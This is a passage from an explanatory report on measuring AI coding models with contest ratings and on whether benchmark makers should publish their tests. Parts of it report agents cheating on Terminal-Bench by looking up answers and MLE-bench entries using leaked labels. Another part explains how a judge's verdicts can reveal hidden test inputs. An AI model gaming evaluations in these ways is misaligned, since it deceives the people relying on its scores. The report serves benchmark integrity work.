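| Hardest first, at the same times | 5,540 |
| All four at the start | 6,500 |

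The programs and verdicts are the same in every row. A human with 5,000 points would beat the model in the first row and lose to it in the other two.

This is the most secure of the study's three findings. The researcher only recalculates the points for each order, so an error in the tests is present in all of them and can't create the difference by itself. The 394 points are also in line with Zheng and colleagues' estimate that assuming instant submission adds 200 to 300.

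A model's speed depends on how many processors the company gives it, so no order is obviously right. A researcher can calculate the rating under several orders and report the range.

#### Contest division

Stronger contestants compete in the harder Codeforces divisions, and in principle the rating equation accounts for this. Finishing fourth against five humans rated 2000 to 2800 gives a rating of 2039, which is higher than the 1961 for finishing first against five rated 1200 to 2000.

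The equation works well only if the model's strengths are spread across easy and hard problems as a human's are. A model that quickly solves every easy problem but never solves a hard one could win the weaker contest and come last in the stronger one. The win gives a rating of 1961, but the equation has no solution for last place, so the software falls back on a preset minimum. If that minimum is 0, the model's two ratings are almost 2,000 points apart.

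The 1,122-point difference is large enough that division almost certainly matters, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The study has few contests in each division. With five in each of two divisions and CodeElo's spread, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 190 to 316 points. Chance also tends to exaggerate the largest of many such differences. The numbers of contests given for the divisions don't add up to 37, so it's unclear which contests each average covers.

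Weak tests are a bigger problem for this comparison than for submission order. The team acknowledges that its tests may miss unusual cases and so inflate the ratings, but it reports no check against official verdicts, so it gives no error rates. In HardTests, by He and colleagues, accepted programs were least likely to be correct on the hardest problems. If the same is true here, the ratings are inflated more for the harder division than for the easier one.

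#### Repeated runs

The 349-point difference between a model's average ratings is surprisingly large for repeated runs on identical contests. If each average covered all 37 contests, and the model's rating varied with a standard deviation of 500 points per contest, three averages would typically span about 140 points. Even that estimate is too high, because part of CodeElo's standard deviation comes from differences between contests, which stay the same when a model repeats them.

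The averages may cover fewer contests, such as those in a single division, or a few contests with extreme placements may have raised or lowered one of them. The ratings for each contest and run would settle the question. The team has promised to release its data and code, which would also let others submit a sample of the programs to Codeforces and measure how often the tests are wrong.

The team concludes that comparing ratings without standard settings is unreliable and potentially misleading. This warning is fair for ratings from different sources, but it applies much less when one team tests two models on the same contests, with the same tests and submission times.

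### Why DeepSeek-R1 has two ratings

*When Elo Lies* opens with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose published rating changed by nearly 500 points. The model's original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a rating of 2029, higher than 96.3% of human participants. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated model, R1-0528, in May 2025, it listed the original at 1530 and the update at 1930.

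The original model's two ratings, 2029 and 1530, come from different divisions. DeepSeek calculated the 2029 from ten Division 2 contests, with tests written by experts. The 1530 comes from the model card for the update, where its row is labeled "Codeforces-Div1 (Rating)" in both Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528* and NVIDIA's copy. So the 1530 is a rating on harder contests, not a correction of the 2029.

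Other rows of the card support this reading. For nine benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and software repair, the original model's score is identical to the one in the paper. Only its Codeforces rating and LiveCodeBench score changed, and both benchmarks have a new set of problems. The LiveCodeBench score fell from 65.9% to 63.5% after DeepSeek moved the set's end date from January to May 2025.

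The sampling settings don't explain the gap either. DeepSeek used the same temperature (which controls how random the output is) and drew 16 responses per problem both times. The limit on response length rose from about 32,000 tokens to 64,000, which should have helped the model if it made any difference.

Chance could account for part of the gap. If scores vary between contests as much as CodeElo's do, a rating averaged over ten contests has a standard error of 95 to 158 points. If the Division 1 rating also comes from ten contests, the difference between the two ratings has a standard error of 134 to 224, so a gap of 499 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The card doesn't give the number of contests or describe the tests, which may also have changed.

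It is easy to leave out the division when reporting a rating. The update raised the model's rating by 400 points on the same contests, from 1530 to 1930, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported those figures without mentioning that they were for Division 1. A reader who compared 1930 with the 2029 in the original paper might conclude that the update had made the model about 100 points worse.

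A similar problem affects the original paper's table, which lists OpenAI's o1 at 2061, just above R1 at 2029. DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The two ratings therefore come from different evaluations, and the 32-point gap is almost no evidence of which model is better.

Two ratings can also disagree when neither includes Division 1. DeepSeek lists OpenAI's o1-mini at 1820, while CodeElo gives it 1578. The contests, tests and rules on attempts all differed, and DeepSeek's smaller set makes its rating more subject to chance. A fair comparison therefore requires more than naming the division.

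### What a rating report must state

A rating report needs the same details of judge, tests and attempts as any other score, along with error rates for substitute tests. It should also state:

- **The contests**, by number, date and division. This matters even for people who run the same code. The program that Quan and colleagues released asks the user for a first and last contest number, and its example covers 2000 to 2030. Someone who enters a different range gets a rating on different contests.
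- **Missing problems.** If the researcher left out an interactive problem, the report should explain whether the human scores still include it.
- **Submission times.** A second rating with all programs submitted at the start would let readers compare the result with CodeElo's.
- **The human field.** Codeforces rounds can include unofficial participants, and adding them changes both the model's place and the list of human ratings in the equation.
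- **The formula**, including whether it adds 1 to the sum and what it does with places that have no finite rating. If the software caps ratings at 4,000 instead of 3,500, each capped result in a ten-contest average adds another 50 points.
- **The spread**, both between contests and between runs. A table with one rating per contest and run is better still, because readers can then compare models on the contests they share.
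- **The model's settings**, including the programming language, the limit on response length and any tools.

Most of the details needed to interpret a rating fit in one sentence. An entry for a hypothetical model might read: "1710, with a standard error of 80, over 20 listed Division 2 contests from March to June 2026; mean of five runs, which ranged from 1650 to 1780; C++, up to eight attempts per problem, all submitted in the first minute." If another team later reports 1790 for the same model on the same contests, readers can tell from the standard error, but not from the two ratings alone, that the gap is small enough to be chance.

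## Releasing tests or keeping them private

A benchmark maker with a working local judge has to decide whether to publish its tests. If the tests are public, other people can score programs and look for errors in the judge, but models can also be trained on them. If the tests are private, outsiders depend on the maker, much as anyone who wants to use CodeElo's submission system needs a token from Alibaba.

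### The case for privacy

Models memorise published benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment that gave base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions) a few examples from a benchmark and let them continue the text. Some wrote out other examples from the same test set, including the reference solutions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, or about 157 of its 164 short programming problems.

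A model can also learn what a benchmark's tests check without memorising answers. The same paper cites an experiment in which small changes to familiar coding tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames, sharply lowered many agents' scores.

Agents with web access can look up the answers. This is the most common form of cheating on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, according to its *Leaderboard Integrity Update*. In response, the team has an AI judge examine every passing run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) attributes part of AI research agents' high scores to leaked answers and calls for strictly controlling access to benchmarks.

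Blocking websites is an alternative, but it takes constant work. For Humanity's Last Exam, a general knowledge and reasoning test, Anthropic blocked about 40 web address patterns, ranging from all of Hugging Face to individual forum posts.

Researchers at Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, take the strictest view. In *Position* (2025), they argue that an evaluation has leaked as soon as someone shares its test data online or sends it to a model. By that standard, even a private benchmark leaks the first time its maker tests a model on another company's servers. Contest benchmarks are less exposed because the model needs only the problem statement. The judge then runs the tests on the benchmark maker's machine, so the AI company never receives them.

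Some makers have no choice, because the tests belong to a contest site such as AtCoder.

#### Hiding tests does not hide solutions

Codeforces shows only part of each long test, but this has not kept its problems out of training data. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems from before and after September 2021, when most of its training data ended. Among the older problems, GPT-4's programs passed more tests on those that appeared more often on GitHub, where programmers share code. The researchers found no such link among the newer problems.

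A memorised solution also helps a model more than memorised tests do. A solution to the largest-sum problem takes about ten lines, while a single test can contain 200,000 numbers. Keeping tests private therefore mainly stops developers from training or tuning a model to exploit gaps in those tests. A benchmark maker needs unpublished problems to guard against memorised solutions.

Exposure doesn't always raise scores measurably. Zou and colleagues found little sign of contamination in LiveOIBench. For *MLE-bench*, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) rewrote every competition description to make it hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of its attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. But both studies tested particular models, and Chan and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for future ones.

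### The case for release

When a benchmark is public, outsiders can find faults that its makers missed. In September 2025, jvpoulos reported in *Fix champs-scalar-coupling to include test molecule structures* that one MLE-bench task required predictions about molecules but left out the structures needed to make them. OpenAI's project page, *MLE-bench*, now lists known problems with 11 of the benchmark's 75 competitions. In four of them, the files given to the agent leak information about the answers. An agent that exploited all four could raise its overall score by up to 5.3 percentage points. Users could not have discovered these problems if the benchmark had been private.

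Releasing tests also lets people work around faults and measure their effect on scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running 484 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark that asks models to fix real software bugs. On one leaderboard, leaving out the other 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Published results have uses the makers didn't plan for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* provides the results of 134 systems on each of those 500 tasks, 67,000 in all. The lab used 80% of them to estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty, and the estimates predicted the remaining results well. The lab didn't have to run any of the systems again.

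#### Which uses a leak affects

The risk from publishing tests depends on what other researchers do with them. If they rescore saved programs, a leak can't affect the result, because the programs already exist. Rerunning an old model is also safe if its training ended before the release and it has no web access. Extending the benchmark to newer models is risky because they may have trained on the published material.

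A maker can therefore score today's models first and publish the tests later. Others can then check the original scores, even if the tests are no longer suitable for new models.

### Designs between the two

Benchmark makers can also release some material and hold back the rest, or control how people use it.

| Design | What outsiders can run | How often | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
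| Public part and private part | The public part | No limit | The parts may differ in difficulty, and outsiders can't check the private one |
| Release after a delay | Nothing at first, then everything | No limit after release | Later models may train on the tests |
| New versions, with old ones frozen | Every published version | No limit | Old versions keep their faults, and scores from different versions are not comparable |
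| Hosted scoring | Any model, through the maker's service | Up to a quota | The service may change or close, and its replies can reveal the tests |
| Generators and seeds | Everything, after rebuilding the tests | No limit | Source data may disappear, and anyone can rebuild the answers |

Four benchmarks from outside programming contests show how some of these designs work in practice.

#### SWE-bench Pro: public and private tasks

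SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built at Scale AI, has 1,865 software tasks from 41 code repositories, in three parts:

- The public set has 731 tasks, which anyone can download and run without a quota.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale Labs reports results for it on a separate leaderboard.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks, which Scale AI keeps for internal evaluations and future analysis. It does not publish scores for them on its public leaderboards.

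The public and held-out tasks in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* come from public code with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. According to the paper, this makes AI companies highly likely to leave the code out of training data. But a licence can't stop a company from downloading it, so this protection depends on how carefully each company filters its data.

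The commercial set is better protected because it hides the code as well as the tests. But by Kaggle's standard, it still leaks whenever Scale AI tests a model on another company's servers.

A model that does much better on the public set than on the commercial one may have seen the public tasks in training, but the startups' code could also be harder, or the gap could be due to chance. If a model solves about half the tasks in each set, chance is an unlikely explanation once the gap reaches about seven percentage points. Randomly splitting tasks from the same repositories into public and private sets would make the two easier to compare, but the private set would then contain code that is already public.

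The Center for AI Safety tests every model on the public set's 731 tasks with one uniform setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This is an independent measurement but not an exact rerun of Scale AI's results, because a different setup can change a score. For a closer match, the code repository for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has notes on reproducing the paper's results. Outsiders can't make the same check on the commercial set without access to the startups' code.

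#### MirrorCode: three private programs

Epoch AI, a research group, released MirrorCode in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It developed the benchmark with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and look at some of the tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so a program that merely stores the visible answers will fail.

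Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* has 25 target programs, of which 22 are open and three are private. The open programs provide 132 tasks, because the model can rebuild each one in six programming languages. Outsiders can run these tasks as often as they like, but cost is a serious obstacle. One attempt at a bioinformatics program cost $251, and one at a larger program cost $2,600 and took 19 days.

An outsider also can't run the full leaderboard version, because two of its 15 programs are private. If a model solves half of the tasks for the 13 open programs, its score on all 15 could be from 43% to 57%, depending on how it does on the other two. The leaderboard also uses different languages and budgets from the original paper, and Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

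The leaderboard scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, and METR is not an independent check because it helped build the benchmark. Keeping three programs private only partly protects against memorisation, because the target programs are mostly open-source software and models have probably seen the original code. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to know. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out some effect.

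#### SWE-bench Multimodal: hosted scoring

SWE-bench Multimodal consists of software bugs that people reported with images, such as screenshots. Its makers publish the test tasks but, as SWE-bench announced in January 2025, keep the evaluation private. A researcher runs a model locally, then uses a command-line tool to send the model's proposed fixes to the makers' service.

The service limits how much each user can submit. According to SWE-bench's *Submit to Multimodal Leaderboard*, quotas reset every 30 days, and researchers can ask for more by email. To appear on the leaderboard, they must also submit a description of their system, which the team reviews by hand. The team runs the leaderboard for free and promises only to update it as soon as possible, so there may be a wait.

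For a researcher, this is like submitting to Codeforces, except that they have clear permission and can ask someone for a larger quota. They still depend on a service that can change. The benchmark began with 517 tasks, while SWE-bench now lists 480, so an old score and a new one may cover different tasks.

Quotas also protect the tests, because a judge's replies can reveal them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) lists error messages and repeated scores among the ways an agent can infer hidden information.

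A contest judge's verdicts could reveal parts of its hidden tests. Suppose a hidden test starts with a number between 1 and 1,000,000,000. A program can read the number and crash if its last binary digit is 1. The verdict, "runtime error" or "wrong answer", reveals that digit. The number has at most 30 binary digits, so 30 submissions, each checking a different digit, reveal all of it. If the judge gives a separate verdict for each test, the same 30 submissions reveal the first number in every test.

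A hosted service can slow this down by returning only the overall score, but honest users then get less help finding out why a program failed. A small quota also hurts them, because it rules out the large experiments that make local judging useful.

The private evaluation doesn't guarantee that reported scores are comparable. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of SWE-bench Multimodal from the public development tasks. It removed one task, dropped ten unreliable tests from four others, and listed all of these removals. Outsiders can check the result more easily than a score from the hidden evaluation, but the two should not be compared directly.

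Because the team publishes each entrant's proposed fixes, someone with enough quota could resubmit them. This would show whether the service still gives the same score, but not whether its tests are correct.

#### MLE-bench: scripts in place of data

In MLE-bench, an AI agent builds a model that makes predictions from data, as human entrants do on Kaggle. Kaggle often keeps the test data secret even after a competition ends. Chan and colleagues therefore wrote scripts that download the public training data and set part of it aside, usually 10%, as a new test set. They also wrote a grading program for each competition.

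The agents were scored on these substitute tests and the humans on the original ones. To check that the scores are comparable, the team confirmed that Kaggle's example submissions scored about the same on both test sets.

Publishing scripts instead of data respects the owners' licences, but each user still depends on Kaggle for access to the data. Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench*, a third-party version of the benchmark, requires users to join each competition by hand before they can download its data. In 2024 one user could not download one competition's data because the button for joining it no longer worked, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/mle-bench issues and pull requests*.

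Grading has no queue or quota, but the full benchmark takes a lot of resources to run. Its data takes up 3.3 terabytes and takes about two days to prepare. One run allows 24 hours for each competition, or 1,800 hours of graphics processor time in total. In the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview used about 142 million tokens per run. OpenAI suggests a set of 22 easier competitions for researchers who don't have these resources.

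The design also makes cheating easier, because anyone who runs the scripts has the answers. In one version of the leaderboard, the top two of 26 entries, with scores of 77.8% and 62.7%, used leaked test labels. OpenAI knows because the teams disclosed it. A team that didn't disclose the same practice could appear to have followed the rules.

Other teams submitted 20 of the 26 entries, but these mostly test new agents, so they extend the original results without reproducing them. Twelve of the entries have no public source code, so no one else can rerun them. By October 2026 the leaderboard had paused new submissions. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) attributes the pause partly to concern about the fairness of agents that use public competition material, which can include winning solutions.

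Programming contest benchmarks can avoid some of these problems because their generators don't need another site's data. A benchmark's maker could publish the generators but keep the seeds (the starting values for the random numbers) secret until scoring ends. Developers would know what kinds of tests to expect, but not the exact inputs. They could still exploit types of error that the generators never test for.

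#### Delays and frozen versions

Releasing tests after the contest, as the IOI does, works well for checking the scores of models that entered at the time. Testing later models requires new problems, which is why *InteractBench* plans a new version every six months.

Freezing old versions keeps their scores comparable but also preserves their faults. OpenAI has postponed fixes to MLE-bench until a second version so that existing leaderboard entries remain valid. Until then, new entries must still include a competition that OpenAI says it should drop because one field gives away the answer.

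Scores on a new version also can't be compared with earlier scores unless somebody runs some of the old models on it. If a new model scores 60% on the second version and an old one scored 50% on the first, the second version may simply be easier. Running the old model on the second version would settle this, if that model is still available.

### A community set of LeetCode tests

Volunteers can supply tests too. In August 2026, therepanic used *Show HN* to present openleetcode, a program that judges LeetCode solutions on the user's own computer. It covers about 1,400 of LeetCode's roughly 4,000 problems. It has no quota and needs no account or internet connection.

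The project's contributors write their own tests instead of copying LeetCode's hidden ones. They write individual cases and describe large stress tests in a small purpose-built language. The tests are meant to match LeetCode's in quality as closely as possible, but therepanic acknowledges that a program might pass locally and fail on LeetCode. He expects this to be rare but gives no measured error rate.

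For someone practising for a job interview, that may be good enough. A researcher would first need to check the tests against programs with known LeetCode verdicts, as with any other substitute tests. Because the repository is open, anyone who finds a missing case can add it. The tests can therefore change from week to week, so a published score should name the exact version used.

### What to release

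A benchmark maker who wants others to be able to check a score should publish the following:

- Problems and tests, with a version number and a hash for each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Even if the tests must stay private, publishing their hashes lets the maker show later that nobody has altered them.
- Checkers, interactors and validators, as source code.
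- The container, with its own hash.
- Time and memory limits for each language, the type of processor, and the rule for repeating failed runs.
- Raw model programs, including the failed ones. The full replies and prompts are useful too, because they let others check the extraction step.
- The verdict and run time for every test. The best attempts at rebuilding one MirrorCode program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is very different from failing hundreds, although neither counts as a full solution. If the tests are private, the maker has to weigh this detail against what it reveals.
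- Agreement with official verdicts, as separate rates for accepted and rejected programs. The maker should state how many programs they checked and where those came from.

Releases often omit the raw programs, although the programs are small and can save other researchers a great deal of money. CodeElo's evaluation produced up to 102,168 programs, which would take up about 300 megabytes at an assumed three kilobytes each.

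Writing them again could be expensive. If each program took 84,000 tokens, as with one of NVIDIA's olympiad models, eight programs for each of 387 problems would take about 260 million tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, this would cost $1,300 for one model and about $43,000 for all 33. Rescoring the saved programs requires no tokens. On the assumptions used earlier for LiveOIBench, a 64-core computer could judge all 33 models' programs in just over a day.

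If somebody finds a faulty checker two years later, they can correct it, rejudge the same programs and publish a new table, even if some of the models are no longer available. They can also run the programs on stronger tests to see which models benefited most from the old tests. The benchmark's maker would have to save programs from several runs to show how much a score varies between them.
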